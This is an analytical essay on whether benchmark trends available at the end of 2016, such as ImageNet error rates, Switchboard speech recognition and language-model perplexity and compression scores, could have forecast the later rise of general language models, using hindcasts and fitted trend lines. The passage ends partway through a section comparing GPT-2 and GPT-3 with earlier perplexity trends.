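# Could benchmark trends before 2017 have predicted the progress of language models?

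## The question and the terms it needs

At the end of 2016, researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) measured progress one task at a time. Some tests measured how often a program mislabeled photographs, and others measured how many words it got wrong when transcribing recorded telephone calls. Separate tests covered translation, reading, text prediction and common sense. A forecaster on 31 December 2016 could have plotted the best published scores on each test over time and extended the trends. Six years later, the field had general language models, which are single systems trained mainly to predict text that can translate, answer questions and write computer programs on request. How much of this could the forecaster have predicted from those trends?

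We can test this with a hindcast, a forecast made now using only the data available at an earlier date and then checked against what happened. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), a study of production costs, describes the exercise as "pretending to be in the past". Forecasts actually made in the past are a poor substitute because, as *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), a research agenda, points out, few people stated them precisely enough to be scored later. The cutoff here is 31 December 2016, and a fit may use only results published by then. Hindsight is harder to exclude than later data, because anyone working in 2026 knows that text prediction turned out to matter and will look at that series first. A forecaster in 2016 had more than a hundred measures to choose from without knowing this.

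### What happened after 2016

In June 2017 researchers, most of them at Google, introduced the Transformer, a neural network design that relates each word in a passage to the others and trains efficiently on many chips at once. They tested it mainly on translation. A year later OpenAI used the design for its first GPT model. In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues noted that unlabeled text was abundant, while labeled examples of any particular task were scarce. They therefore trained a model to predict large amounts of general text (pretraining), then adjusted it on labeled examples of each task. Google's BERT, in October 2018, followed the same two steps but learned by filling in missing words. Both models still needed further training for every task, which produced a separate specialized model for each one.

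OpenAI's GPT-2, released in February 2019, could attempt some tasks without that further round or any examples, which researchers call zero-shot use. GPT-3, more than a hundred times larger, followed in May 2020. It handled many tasks few-shot, meaning from a handful of examples in its prompt, the text a user gives it. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public, using a descendant of GPT-3 with extra training to follow instructions. By late 2026 language models were completing software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and had proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades. The two developments to explain are the rise in scores and the shift from a separate system for each task to one system for many.

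### Benchmarks, baselines and ceilings

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) defines a benchmark as a dataset and a metric that a community of researchers adopts as a shared way to compare methods. The dataset supplies the test items and sometimes the training examples. The metric turns a system's answers into a single number.

A benchmark series is the best published scores on one fixed test, ordered by date. It includes only records, so a 2015 system that does worse than a 2014 system adds no point. The test must stay fixed so that scores from different years can be compared. The Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot contest, sets new questions each time. In *Measuring the Progress of AI Research*, Eckersley and Nasser (2017) list its top scores as 89.2 percent in 2014, 83.3 in 2015 and 90 in 2016, and warn that the measure is not stable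 because the questions change. The drop in 2015 could mean that the chatbots got worse or that the questions got harder.

A benchmark's metric may not measure the general ability the benchmark is meant to test. In the ImageNet Challenge, a yearly contest in labeling photographs, a system may make five guesses per picture, and its answer counts as correct if the right label is among them. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) questions whether this rule captures what success at image classification means. Fitting a curve to ImageNet results can predict the five-guess error rate, but it can't show how well that rate reflects the ability to recognize images in general.

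A human baseline is the score that people get on the same benchmark, and it depends on who took the test and how. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations, developers should report the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they could use. Few reports give this much detail. *HumanVQA* (2026), a study of human performance on questions about images, audited 101 reports on benchmarks that combine pictures and language. Of these, 49 included a human baseline, and only one stated a time limit. The audit covers recent reports and not the tests of 2016, but any forecast of "human level" has the same problem, because testing different people or allowing more time per question can change the target score and therefore the predicted date.

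A benchmark's ceiling is the highest score a system can reach. For a percentage of correct answers, it is 100, or somewhat less if the answer key contains mistakes. Points in many video games have no obvious ceiling. The human baseline is not a ceiling, since a system can pass it. Near the ceiling, a benchmark stops separating the best systems, which researchers call saturation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) notes that a test far too hard for every model also shows no difference between them. Scores on such a test stay flat, and we can't tell from them when they will start to rise.

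### How to extend a trend

To extend a trend, a forecaster chooses a series and a scale, fits a line, and reads off either the value at some date or the date of some value. The scale deserves the most thought because a straight line means something different on each one. A straight line on the raw score means that systems gain the same number of points every year, which would eventually take them past 100 percent. A straight line on the logarithm of the error rate means that the error shrinks by the same fraction every year and never reaches zero. The third common choice is the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share of correct answers. A straight line on that scale becomes an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, on the raw score, which rises slowly at first, quickly in the middle, and slowly again near the top.

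CIFAR-100, a test in which systems sort small pictures into 100 categories, shows how much the choice matters. The best score that Eckersley and Nasser list rose from 54.23 percent correct in June 2012 to 77.29 percent in May 2016. A line through those two points, the simplest possible fit, gives the following results, with a target of 99 percent used only for illustration.

| Scale | Forecast for the end of 2020 | Date of 99 percent correct |
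|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 104 percent, which is impossible | early 2020 |
| Logarithm of error | 90 percent | late 2033 |
| Log-odds | 92 percent | late 2028 |

The two usable scales give forecasts for 2020 that differ by about two points and dates for reaching 99 percent that differ by five years. The data from before the cutoff give no reason to prefer either scale.

Even the slope is less reliable than it looks. CIFAR-100 has only nine record scores in that period, and a single result in September 2014 raised the record by more than ten points, almost half of the total gain. There was no new record for the next 15 months. A forecaster would have drawn a much flatter line in August 2014 than in October.

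Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested the log-odds method on recent language models in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. They fitted sigmoids to the best scores at each release date, using only older models, and then predicted the scores of newer ones. Across six benchmarks and 38 models, the typical error (root-mean-square) was 0.125 on a scale from 0 to 1. It fell to 0.082 when they first forecast a general capability score, derived from each model's results on many benchmarks, and then used it to predict the individual benchmark scores. A forecaster in 2016 could hardly have used this second approach, because it requires results from the same systems on many different tests, and most systems then were built for only one.

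Such fits also assume upper and lower limits for the curve. Pimpale and colleagues set the ceiling at 1 for every benchmark except RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks, where they used 1.67 based on its creators' estimates of the best achievable results. Guessing on a test with four options already earns about 25 percent, so *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) uses a sigmoid with a floor. It also separates fit error, the distance between a curve and the scores used to draw it, from extrapolation error, the distance between the curve and scores outside that range. A low fit error is easy to get with nine points, and only the extrapolation error is relevant to forecasting.

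How fast should that error grow with time? A forecaster at the cutoff already had an answer to hand. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, hindcast the costs of 53 technologies, treating the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift: each year it moves by a constant amount plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. The forecast is the latest value plus the average past change multiplied by the number of years ahead. Suppose there are m past yearly changes, the shocks have variance K², and the forecast reaches τ years ahead. The variance of the forecast error is then

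K²(τ + τ²/m).

The first term comes from future shocks. The second comes from estimating the slope on limited data, and it grows with the square of the forecast horizon. When the slope is estimated from six yearly changes, the typical error six years ahead is about 3.2 times the error one year ahead.

Farmer and Lafond found that their hindcast errors matched a version of this model well once they allowed successive shocks to be correlated. They also report that breaks in trend were not common or large enough to ruin the forecasts. Both results are encouraging for trend extrapolation in general, but a test score has a maximum, whereas a cost can keep falling by a constant fraction for decades. They also considered series of 15 or 20 points short, and pooled many technologies to get reliable results. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* notes that the errors for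 a single technology are not independent of one another, so repeating the hindcast from many starting years does not make up for a lack of series.

### Score, date and generality

"Could the trends have predicted it?" runs together three questions that can have different answers.

The score question is whether a trend predicts later scores on the same benchmark. A hindcast succeeds on this question if the later record falls inside the error range the method gave in advance, and if the forecast is closer to that record than a guess of no change. Without the second condition, a method could pass by giving a range wide enough to cover any score.

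The date question is whether a trend predicts when a system reaches the human baseline. A forecast succeeds if it is within a year or two of the actual date over a five-year horizon, using a human baseline published before the cutoff. Predicting the date is usually harder than predicting the score. Where a benchmark score rises by half a point a year, a two-point error in the predicted score means a four-year error in the predicted date.

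The generality question is whether a trend predicts that one system will do many tasks for which it had no separate training. Correct forecasts for photographs, speech and translation would not answer it, since each could come true through a system trained only on labeled examples of that task. Predicting generality would require a series of pre-cutoff values for the breadth of a single system, such as the number of tasks it can do without task-specific training. When extrapolated, that series would have to rise toward what GPT-3 did in 2020.

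The generality question only requires counting how many tasks on a stated list one system can do, which is an ordinary measurement even if somebody has to choose the list. Some researchers doubt that any benchmark could supply a series that measures generality. Raji and colleagues argue that a dataset is always finite, specific and tied to a context, and that supposedly general benchmarks are collections of whatever tasks their makers had within reach. This is a persuasive objection to inferring general intelligence from a test score, but counting tasks doesn't require that inference.

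### Two records from 2017

The closest thing to a full inventory of the series available at the cutoff is a public notebook of data and code that Peter Eckersley and Yomna Nasser compiled at the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group. EFF launched it in June 2017, the month the Transformer paper appeared. EFF said there was no good single place to find the best results in machine learning, and that it wanted to know which kinds of AI called for legal, political and technical attention. Although the notebook postdates the cutoff of 31 December 2016, much of its content already existed by then. Eckersley and Nasser merged existing collections, including Rodrigo Benenson's tables of image recognition results and Gabriel Synnaeve's of speech recognition, and filled gaps from the research literature.

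Eckersley and Nasser sorted the field into problems, metrics for each problem, and measurements, meaning the score of one system on one metric at one date. The September 2017 version of their collection has 58 problems, 134 metrics and 1,702 measurements. The metrics cover the field unevenly, with 58 for real-time video games, 41 for language and 27 for vision, including some overlap. Nearly all the video game metrics are for Atari 2600 games. They marked 62 metrics as solved, including 46 for video games and 7 for language. They had no metric for 34 of the 58 problems, and the one they proposed for generality had no result.

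The first AI Index, a report by a Stanford-led group, appeared in November 2017 and had a wider purpose. Stanford HAI's *The 2017 AI Index Report* (2017) combines measures of activity, such as conference attendance and venture capital, with technical performance measures and a list of areas where systems were nearing or passing human scores. Stanford News' *Stanford-led artificial intelligence index tracks emerging field* counts at least 18 measures, many of them about papers, course enrollment, startups and jobs. It also names EFF as a data supplier, so agreement between the index and EFF's notebook is not independent confirmation.

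Both records include results from 2017, which must be removed before fitting a trend. This leaves little data for some series. The notebook lists 25 exact-match scores on the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, a reading test, and only eight of them predate the cutoff, all from November and December 2016. Some scores dated 2016 may also come from later revisions. Papers often go through several revisions with different scores, and Eckersley and Nasser admit that for roughly their first hundred measurements they did not check carefully which revision first reported the result. For a score dated close to the end of 2016, the only safe course is to check the earliest version of the paper.

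## Image and speech recognition error rates

Error rates for labeling photographs and transcribing telephone calls were the clearest trends available before 2017. Both had been falling for more than five years and had dropped by well over half. If extrapolating a trend works for any AI benchmark, it should work for these.

### Seven years of ImageNet

According to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the ImageNet contest gave every team the same training set of about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories and scored every team on the same hidden test set. The usual measure is the top-5 error, the share of pictures for which none of a system's five guesses is correct. The table shows the error that Eckersley and Nasser list for each year's contest, beside a straight line fitted to the logarithms of the seven results before the cutoff.

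| Year | Top-5 error (percent) | Fitted line (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2 | 34.7 |
| 2011 | 25.8 | 23.0 |
| 2012 | 16.4 | 15.3 |
| 2013 | 11.7 | 10.1 |
| 2014 | 7.4 | 6.7 |
| 2015 | 3.6 | 4.5 |
| 2016 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 2017 | 2.25 | 2.0 (forecast) |

With the error in percent, the line is

ln(error) = 2.317 − 0.410 × (year − 2013).

In the formula, the error falls by about 34 percent a year, because e^(−0.410) is about 0.66. For 2017, the formula gives 2.317 − 1.640 = 0.677 for the logarithm of the error, so the error is e^0.677, or 1.97 percent. The winning system in July 2017 had an error of 2.25 percent.

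This hindcast passes both tests for the score question. The result falls within the range of 1.6 to 2.5 percent (plus or minus one standard error) implied by the scatter of the seven points around the line. The hindcast missed by 0.3 percentage points, while a guess of no change would have missed by 0.7. The choice of scale was essential, since a line through the raw error rates predicts minus 4.7 percent.

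Some of the forecast's accuracy was luck. The table's 2014 entry is for the runner-up, VGG. The winner, Google's GoogLeNet, had an error of 6.66 percent, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the organizers' account of the contest. Using that figure lowers the forecast only slightly, to 1.9 percent. A larger problem is that the organizers changed the categories in 2011 and again in 2012, so only the results from 2012 onward come from one fixed test. A line through those five results falls 37 percent a year and predicts 1.7 percent for 2017. The seven-point line came closer to the actual result because slow progress between 2010 and 2011 happened to flatten it.

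### The jump in 2012

A forecaster at the end of 2011 had only two results. The winning error rate had fallen from 28.2 to 25.8 percent, and another fall of the same proportion would have brought it to 23.6 percent in 2012. That year's winner, AlexNet, had an error rate of 16.4 percent. It was a deep neural network, a program with many layers that learns from the pictures which visual patterns matter. Earlier entries had relied on patterns that researchers designed by hand.

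The best 2012 entry from any other team had an error of 26.2 percent, slightly worse than the previous year's winner, so without AlexNet the forecast of 23.6 percent would have been too optimistic. A forecaster could not have told from the two early results that hand-designed methods were about to stall or that a different method was about to overtake them.

AI Impacts, a research group that looks for sudden breaks in technological trends, estimated the size of AlexNet's jump in *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*. By its estimate, the jump equaled three years of progress at the earlier rate when measured by raw error, four years by the logarithm of the error, and six years by the reciprocal. The study calls the shape of the earlier trend "entirely ambiguous" because there is so little history.

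The successful forecast for 2017 depends on this same jump. By 2014 all the top teams were using deep networks, and most of the 34 percent yearly fall comes from the years when they adopted and improved them. Extending the line from 2016 therefore meant assuming, correctly for 2017, that deep networks would keep reducing errors at about the same pace and that nothing would replace them as suddenly as they had replaced the older methods.

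### Mistakes in the answer key

The line through the seven points reaches an error rate of 0.6 percent when extended to 2020. The contest dropped its classification task after 2017, so there is no official result to compare with this forecast. A more serious problem is that far more than 0.6 percent of ImageNet's labels are wrong.

Estimates of how many ImageNet labels are wrong vary with the method. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) cites a study in which paid online workers reviewed labels that an algorithm had flagged as suspicious. That study found 5.83 percent of labels to be wrong. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) had people reassess the validation set, 50,000 pictures that researchers use to check their systems, and ended up with no acceptable label for 3,163 of them (6.3 percent). In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabeled the same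 set with trained annotators. They judged about 12 percent of the original labels incorrect and found that 3.8 percent of the pictures show nothing from any of the 1,000 categories. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) cites an estimate of about 20 percent.

These figures don't set a strict floor for the top-5 error, and the 2017 winner was already below all of them. One reason is that a system with five guesses can include both the true answer and the wrong label. Volkov and colleagues show a photograph of a sidewinder, a North American snake, that ImageNet labels as a Saharan horned viper. The two snakes look almost identical to non-experts, and a system that lists both is marked correct.

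*ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* (2017) gives a better idea of how much room for improvement was left. In its experiment, people looked at the pictures that a network with a top-5 error of 6.44 percent had got wrong, along with the network's five guesses. Counting the guesses they accepted as correct reduced the error to 1.37 percent, so nearly four-fifths of the official errors were answers that a person would allow. To reach an official error of 0.6 percent, a system would have to match the answer key on many pictures where the key is wrong or where several answers are equally good. The score could keep improving, but it would become a worse and worse measure of object recognition.

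The five-guess rule can also make a system look more accurate than it is. The organizers adopted it because many pictures contain several objects and the label names only one. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) found that top-5 accuracy on such pictures is higher than the presence of several objects would explain, which suggests that the extra guesses also hide ordinary mistakes about single objects.

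All of these studies appeared after the cutoff. A forecaster in 2016 could have suspected that the labels contained errors but would not have known how many, and the seven results showed no sign of a limit.

### How people scored on ImageNet

The human error rate usually quoted for ImageNet, 5.1 percent, comes from one person, according to a footnote in AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019* (2019). He was Andrej Karpathy, then a researcher at Stanford, who writes on his website that people jokingly call him the "reference human" for ImageNet. The annotators practiced on a few hundred pictures before moving to the test set, where Karpathy labeled 1,500. An interface showed 13 example photographs beside the name of each category, but he still had to learn a great deal about dog breeds because the contest includes 120 of them.

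The organizers published this baseline in September 2014. About five months later, in February 2015, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) reported an error of 4.94 percent and described it as the first published result better than a person's. *Deep Image* (2015), from the Chinese company Baidu, reported 4.58 percent, a result that Eckersley and Nasser date to April 2015 and mark as withdrawn. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* did not conclude that its system saw better than people in general. It pointed out that people lost points mainly on fine distinctions, such as those between breeds, and on categories they did not realize were on the list.

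The error rates of 4.94 and 5.1 percent are also too close to distinguish, because sampling error alone is about 0.6 points either way with 1,500 pictures. The 2015 contest winner's error rate of 3.6 percent was clearly lower than Karpathy's.

The error rate had already reached the human score of 5.1 percent before the cutoff, but we can test whether an earlier trend would have predicted the date. A line through the logarithms of the 2010 to 2014 results gives 5.7 percent for the 2015 contest and 4.0 percent for the 2016 contest, so it crosses 5.1 percent between them, about a year late. That is a fair result, but the prediction was easy because the record was already close to the human score.

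Choosing a different person would have changed the human baseline much more than that. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) reports a median error of 19 percent for five people who tried the task without special training. AlexNet beat that in 2012. The organizers' second annotator had an error of 12.0 percent, which the 2013 winner beat. The organizers also gave an "optimistic" human error of 2.4 percent, which no contest winner beat until 2017. Depending on the baseline, machines overtook people at ImageNet in 2012, 2013, 2015 or 2017.

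### Speech recognition and the dispute over human parity

Switchboard is a collection of recorded telephone conversations between strangers about assigned topics. The word error rate is the number of words a system gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words spoken. Eckersley and Nasser list word error rates on Switchboard of 16.1 percent in August 2011, 11.5 in 2013, 10.4 in 2014, 8.0 in 2015 and, after several records in 2016, 5.8 percent that December.

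A line fitted to the logarithms of these records shows the error rate falling about 17 percent a year, half as fast as on ImageNet. It predicts an error rate of 5.7 percent for March 2017, when IBM reported 5.5 percent. The forecast is close, but three months is too short to test the trend well, and a forecast of no change would have been only slightly worse.

It was harder to say when machines would match people. For years researchers had cited a human error rate of 4 percent. When Xiong, Droppo and colleagues looked for the source of that figure for *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (2016), they found only a reference to a "personal communication". Their employer, Microsoft, already sent recordings to a commercial transcription company every week, so they added the test conversations to one week's batch without comment. One transcriber typed out each recording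 and a second corrected it. The professionals' error rate was 5.9 percent, and Microsoft's system, at 5.8 percent, had apparently matched them.

IBM's researchers thought 5.9 percent was high and ran their own measurement. In *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*, Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017) had three experienced transcribers listen to the audio three or four times and a senior colleague check their work. After checking, the three had error rates of 5.1, 5.2 and 5.6 percent. IBM used the lowest as the human error rate, so its own system, at 5.5 percent, was still 0.4 percentage points worse.

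Microsoft measured professionals doing routine work, while IBM measured the best result from people taking particular care. Both are reasonable definitions of human performance, but they give different dates for matching it. The fitted line reaches 5.9 percent at the start of 2017, 5.1 percent late that year and the old figure of 4 percent early in 2019. Microsoft's system made about 20 fewer errors than its transcribers in a test of 21,400 words, so a small change in procedure was enough to reverse the result.

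Switchboard was also an unusually favorable test. Saon and colleagues note that 36 of its 40 test speakers also appear in the training data, so a system could learn their voices in advance. On CallHome, a companion test of calls between friends and family, IBM's best human transcriber had an error rate of 6.8 percent, compared with 10.3 percent for IBM's system. Microsoft had measured a human error rate of 11.3 percent on the same calls and reported that its system did better than people there too. The two human error rates differ by 4.5 percentage points, which is about as much as machine error rates on Switchboard fell between 2014 and 2016.

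### What these trends implied for language

A forecaster could have learned from both series that deep networks improve with more data and more computation. The ImageNet organizers say that the large training set and fast graphics chips made it possible to learn directly from pictures. In a more controlled comparison by Xiong and colleagues, one network design had an error rate of 10.0 percent after training on 300 hours of speech and 8.6 percent after 2,000 hours.

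Better methods also improved results. In ImageNet's object detection contest, where a system must also locate each object, the organizers estimated that extra training data added between one and four points to a system's score. One team gained almost six points in a year on the same data by improving its method. The record therefore didn't justify forecasting that progress would come from data and computation alone.

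Microsoft's speech system contained an early, small-scale version of pretraining. It used models that predict the next word to choose between possible transcripts, and adding neural networks to an older word-counting model cut the error rate from 8.6 to 6.6 percent. Xiong and colleagues trained some of these networks first on a mixture of web text and conversations, then on conversations alone. Adding the web text cut the error rate from 7.6 to 7.4 percent. Few forecasters in 2016 would have based a prediction about general language models on a 0.2-point improvement on a speech test.

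Neither series yields a forecast for language itself. There is no way to convert a 34 percent yearly fall in photo-labeling errors into a translation score, and only an analogy could suggest that language would have a breakthrough like the one in image recognition in 2012. The two series are even less useful for predicting generality. Researchers built each record-setting system for one kind of input, and IBM's speech recognition error rate almost doubled when the callers knew each other.

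## Perplexity and text compression

Researchers train language models to predict the next piece of a text. Two benchmark series from before 2017 measured this skill, one on newspaper articles and the other on a copy of Wikipedia. Of the trends a forecaster could have extended in 2016, the trends in these benchmarks tracked the skill closest to what GPT-3 later learned to do.

### How the scores work

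A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word. Once we see which word actually came next, we charge the model −log₂ of the probability it gave that word, measured in bits. A word with a probability of one half costs 1 bit, and a word with a probability of one eighth costs 3. The average cost over the N words of a test text is the cross-entropy:

H = −(1/N) Σ log₂ q(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)

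Here q is the probability the model gave to word wᵢ after reading the words before it. Perplexity turns this average back into a number of choices:

perplexity = 2^H

Suppose a test passage has four words and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/64. They take 1, 2, 3 and 6 bits to encode, an average of 3, so the perplexity is 2³ = 8. On average the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. The last word, which the model predicted badly, accounts for half of the 12 bits.

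Bits per character is the same average taken over characters, without raising 2 to a power at the end. It also measures compression, because an efficient code uses about −log₂ p bits for a character with probability p. At 1.2 bits per character, a text of 1,000 characters fits into 150 bytes instead of the usual 1,000.

The Gradient's *Evaluation Metrics for Language Modeling* gives a rough conversion from bits per character to perplexity, which Alex Graves used for a text with an average of 5.6 characters per word: perplexity = 2^(5.6 × bits per character). By this formula, lowering bits per character from 1.25 to 1.20 reduces perplexity from 128 to 105, or by about 18 percent. Because bits per character is proportional to the logarithm of perplexity, a steady yearly decline in bits per character means that perplexity falls by the same percentage every year.

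Neither measure has a known best value. Cross-entropy is the sum of the text's entropy (its true unpredictability) and the extra bits caused by the model's errors. No model can reduce the entropy, and a published score does not show how large it is. A forecaster therefore knew that the trend had to flatten somewhere above zero but could not tell from the scores where.

### Shannon's guessing game

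The oldest estimate of that limit comes from Claude Shannon's *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), in which a person guessed an unfamiliar text one letter at a time. After a wrong guess, the person tried again until they found the right letter, and Shannon recorded the number of guesses. In one typical passage of 102 symbols, the first guess was right 79 times.

The list of guess counts contains the same information as the text itself. Shannon explained this with an imaginary identical twin who would make exactly the same guesses in the same order. Given only the counts, the twin could rebuild the text. The number of bits needed to encode the counts is therefore enough to encode the text, which gives an upper limit on its entropy. If qᵢ is the share of letters that a person finds on guess number i, Shannon's limits are

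Σ i(qᵢ − qᵢ₊₁) log₂ i ≤ entropy ≤ −Σ qᵢ log₂ qᵢ.

Shannon took his main samples from a biography of Thomas Jefferson and used 27 symbols, the letters and the space. When the reader already knew 100 letters of the passage, the first guess was right 80 times out of 100, and the lower and upper limits came to 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter. Shannon warned of considerable sampling error. He proved the lower limit only for a perfect guesser, but believed from rough calculations that it held for people too.

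Later studies supported different parts of this range. Teahan and Cleary (1996), in *The Entropy of English Using PPM-Based Models*, cite a 1978 experiment in which Cover and King had people bet on the next letter and found an upper limit of 1.25 bits. Mahoney, in *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation*, compared Shannon's two limits with the known entropies of computer models and concluded that the true value is 1.1 bits or less. Eckersley and Nasser quote Shannon's range beside their compression scores and note that later estimates vary by text and are much higher for some.

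### Penn Treebank

The most popular word-prediction test used Wall Street Journal articles from a collection called the Penn Treebank. Its training text is small, about one million words, and simpler than real newspaper text. *An Analysis of Neural Language Modeling at Multiple Scales* (2018) points out that the standard version replaces rare words with a placeholder and removes other features that a language model would normally have to learn.

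The table combines scores from two sources. One is *Perplexity (lower is better) of Neural Language Models* (2018), an online list that leaves out methods that use statistics from the test text. The other is *Transformer-XL* (2019), in which Dai, Yang and colleagues collected results for comparison.

| Year | Best single network | Best combination of models |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 124.7 | 98.3 |
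| 2014 | 78.4 | 68.7 |
| 2016 | 64.0 | none listed |
| 2017 | 54.4 | 61.4 |
| 2018 (to September) | 52.4 | 47.2 |

The record for a single network fell from 78.4 to 64.0 between 2014 and 2016. Another fall of the same proportion gives

64.0 × (64.0 / 78.4) = 52.2

for 2018. The actual figure was 52.4, while a forecast of no change would have missed by almost 12 points.

A forecaster could easily have made worse choices from the same data. A line from the 2012 network to the 2016 one gives a forecast of 46. However, the online list records the 2012 figures as validation scores, measured on text that researchers use to tune a model, so they may not be comparable with the rest. The list also includes a larger version of the 2016 system, dated 2017, with a perplexity of 62.4. Starting from that figure gives a forecast of 49.7. All three forecasts were more accurate than a guess of no change.

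Combined models are harder to forecast. The best published score fell only from 68.7 in 2014 to 64.0 in 2016, and repeating that percentage drop gives 59.6 for 2018, but the best combination reached 47.2. Researchers had gained a lot in 2014 by averaging many networks, which hid two years of steady improvement in the individual networks. The forecast of 52.2 is so accurate partly because it compares only single networks.

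### The Hutter Prize text

The Hutter Prize, launched in 2006, rewards programs that compress a file of 100 million bytes from the English Wikipedia. Researchers also use this file, called enwik8, to test language models. They conventionally train on the first 90 million bytes, tune on the next 5 million and report the score on the last 5 million, according to *Compressive Transformers for Long-Range Sequence Modelling* (2019). Eckersley and Nasser's "Hutter Prize" series lists neural networks scored as language models, not the compression programs that won the prize. The winning program as of April 2019 compressed the whole file to about 1.22 bits per character.

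Before the cutoff, Eckersley and Nasser list records of 1.60 bits per character in June 2011, 1.58 in February 2015, 1.47 in July 2015, 1.32 in July 2016 and 1.313 in October 2016. The simplest forecast draws a line from the first of these to the last. The score fell by 0.287 bits in 5.34 years, or 0.054 bits a year. The end of 2018 is 2.17 years after the last record, so the forecast is

1.313 − 2.17 × 0.054 = 1.20.

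However, almost all of this improvement came after February 2015. A forecaster who noticed this might have drawn the line through only the recent results, but the forecast would then depend heavily on where the line starts. All the lines in the table end at the October 2016 record.

| Start of the line | Score at the start | Fall per year | Forecast for the end of 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2011 | 1.60 | 0.054 | 1.20 |
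| February 2015 | 1.58 | 0.156 | 0.97 |
| July 2015 | 1.47 | 0.119 | 1.06 |
| July 2016 | 1.32 | 0.023 | 1.26 |

In August 2018, Al-Rfou and colleagues reached 1.06 with a 64-layer Transformer, the best score that Dai and colleagues list for that year. The line from July 2015 predicted this score exactly. In January 2019, Dai and colleagues lowered the record to 0.99 with Transformer-XL, a version of the Transformer that can carry information over from earlier passages.

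The forecast of 1.06 depends on starting the line in July 2015. Moving the start back by five months changes the forecast to 0.97, and moving it forward by a year changes it to 1.26. Fitting a line to all five records by least squares, as for ImageNet, gives 1.25, because the slow years before 2015 flatten the slope. Nothing in the data would have given a forecaster a reason to choose July 2015, so the accuracy of the 1.06 forecast may have been luck. The series supports a range from about 0.97 to 1.26, which includes the actual score. Every line in the table comes closer to that score than a guess of no change, which misses by 0.25 bits.

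Over such a short period, the unknown floor matters less than the starting point. If no model could go below Shannon's lower limit of 0.6 bits, and the distance to this floor shrank by a constant fraction each year, the trend from 2011 would predict 1.22 bits instead of 1.20, and the trend from July 2015 would predict 1.11 instead of 1.06. Over a longer period, the prediction depends heavily on the floor, since the straight line from July 2015 reaches zero in late 2027.

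That line stayed close to the record for another year. It gives 1.02 for April 2019 and 0.95 for November 2019. In April, *Dynamic Evaluation of Transformer Language Models* (2019) reported 0.94, using a method that keeps adjusting the model to the test text as the model processes it. The best score without such adjustments was 0.97, which the *Compressive Transformers* paper reported that November.

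It is also unclear which scores existed at the cutoff. Dai and colleagues list scores of 1.27 and 1.24 beside papers they date to 2016. Eckersley and Nasser date the 1.27 to March 2017 and do not list the 1.24. A citation usually gives the year a paper first appeared, but its scores can improve in later revisions. If 1.24 had been available at the end of 2016, the long line would give 1.11 for the end of 2018, and the line from July 2015 would give 0.93. A mistake about the date of this one result would change the forecast by about 0.1 bits, as much as the whole series fell in two years at its long-run rate.

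### Did the Transformer break the trend?

Penn Treebank perplexity fell at about the same average rate in the two years after 2016 as in the two years before. This can look like evidence that the Transformer, introduced in 2017, made little difference to text prediction and that progress would have continued without it.

The figures are right, but they hardly test the claim, because LSTMs, not Transformers, set the Penn Treebank records of 2017 and 2018. An LSTM is a type of recurrent network, which reads a text step by step while carrying forward a summary of what came before. When Dai and colleagues tested Transformer-XL on the benchmark in January 2019, it reached a perplexity of 54.5, worse than the 52.4 that an LSTM had already achieved. The smooth trend shows how fast LSTMs improved on one million words of training text.

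Results differ on benchmarks with more training text. WikiText-103 has about 103 million words of Wikipedia articles for training. Dai and colleagues compared Transformer-XL with an earlier recurrent network, each with 151 million parameters (the numbers a network adjusts during training). The recurrent network had a perplexity of 33.0 and Transformer-XL had 24.0. With 257 million parameters, Transformer-XL reached 18.3, while the best earlier system without a Transformer in their comparison reached 29.9. Researchers had introduced WikiText-103 only in 2016, so there was no earlier trend to compare these results with.

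The Transformer made a moderate jump over the earlier trend in Wikipedia compression. Among models that stay fixed during the test, the best recurrent network that Dai and colleagues list reached 1.24 bits per character with 46 million parameters, while a Transformer with 44 million parameters reached 1.11. That gain of 0.13 bits would have taken almost two and a half years at the rate of improvement since 2011, or just over one year at the faster rate since July 2015.

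The steeper line correctly forecast 1.06 because a new design, the Transformer, arrived in time to continue the rapid improvement of 2015 and 2016. Without the Transformers, the best score by a fixed network in that comparison is 1.24, close to the 1.20 that the long line predicted. Earlier records had also come from a succession of new designs, so a forecaster could have expected more of them, but could not have predicted the Transformer from the scores.

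The Transformer did not visibly break the trend in record results in either series. It clearly outperformed recurrent networks of the same size when there was plenty of text to learn from, but Penn Treebank, which had the smoothest trend, was too small to show this advantage.

### Why GPT-2 and GPT-3 are not points on the same line

GPT-2 had a perplexity of 35.8 on Penn Treebank in 2019, and GPT-3 had 20.5 in 2020. These scores break abruptly from the smooth trend in the table of single networks. At the 2014 to 2016 rate of improvement, the record would have been about 43 in 2020, and would have reached 35.8 in the early 2020s and 20.5 in the late 2020s.

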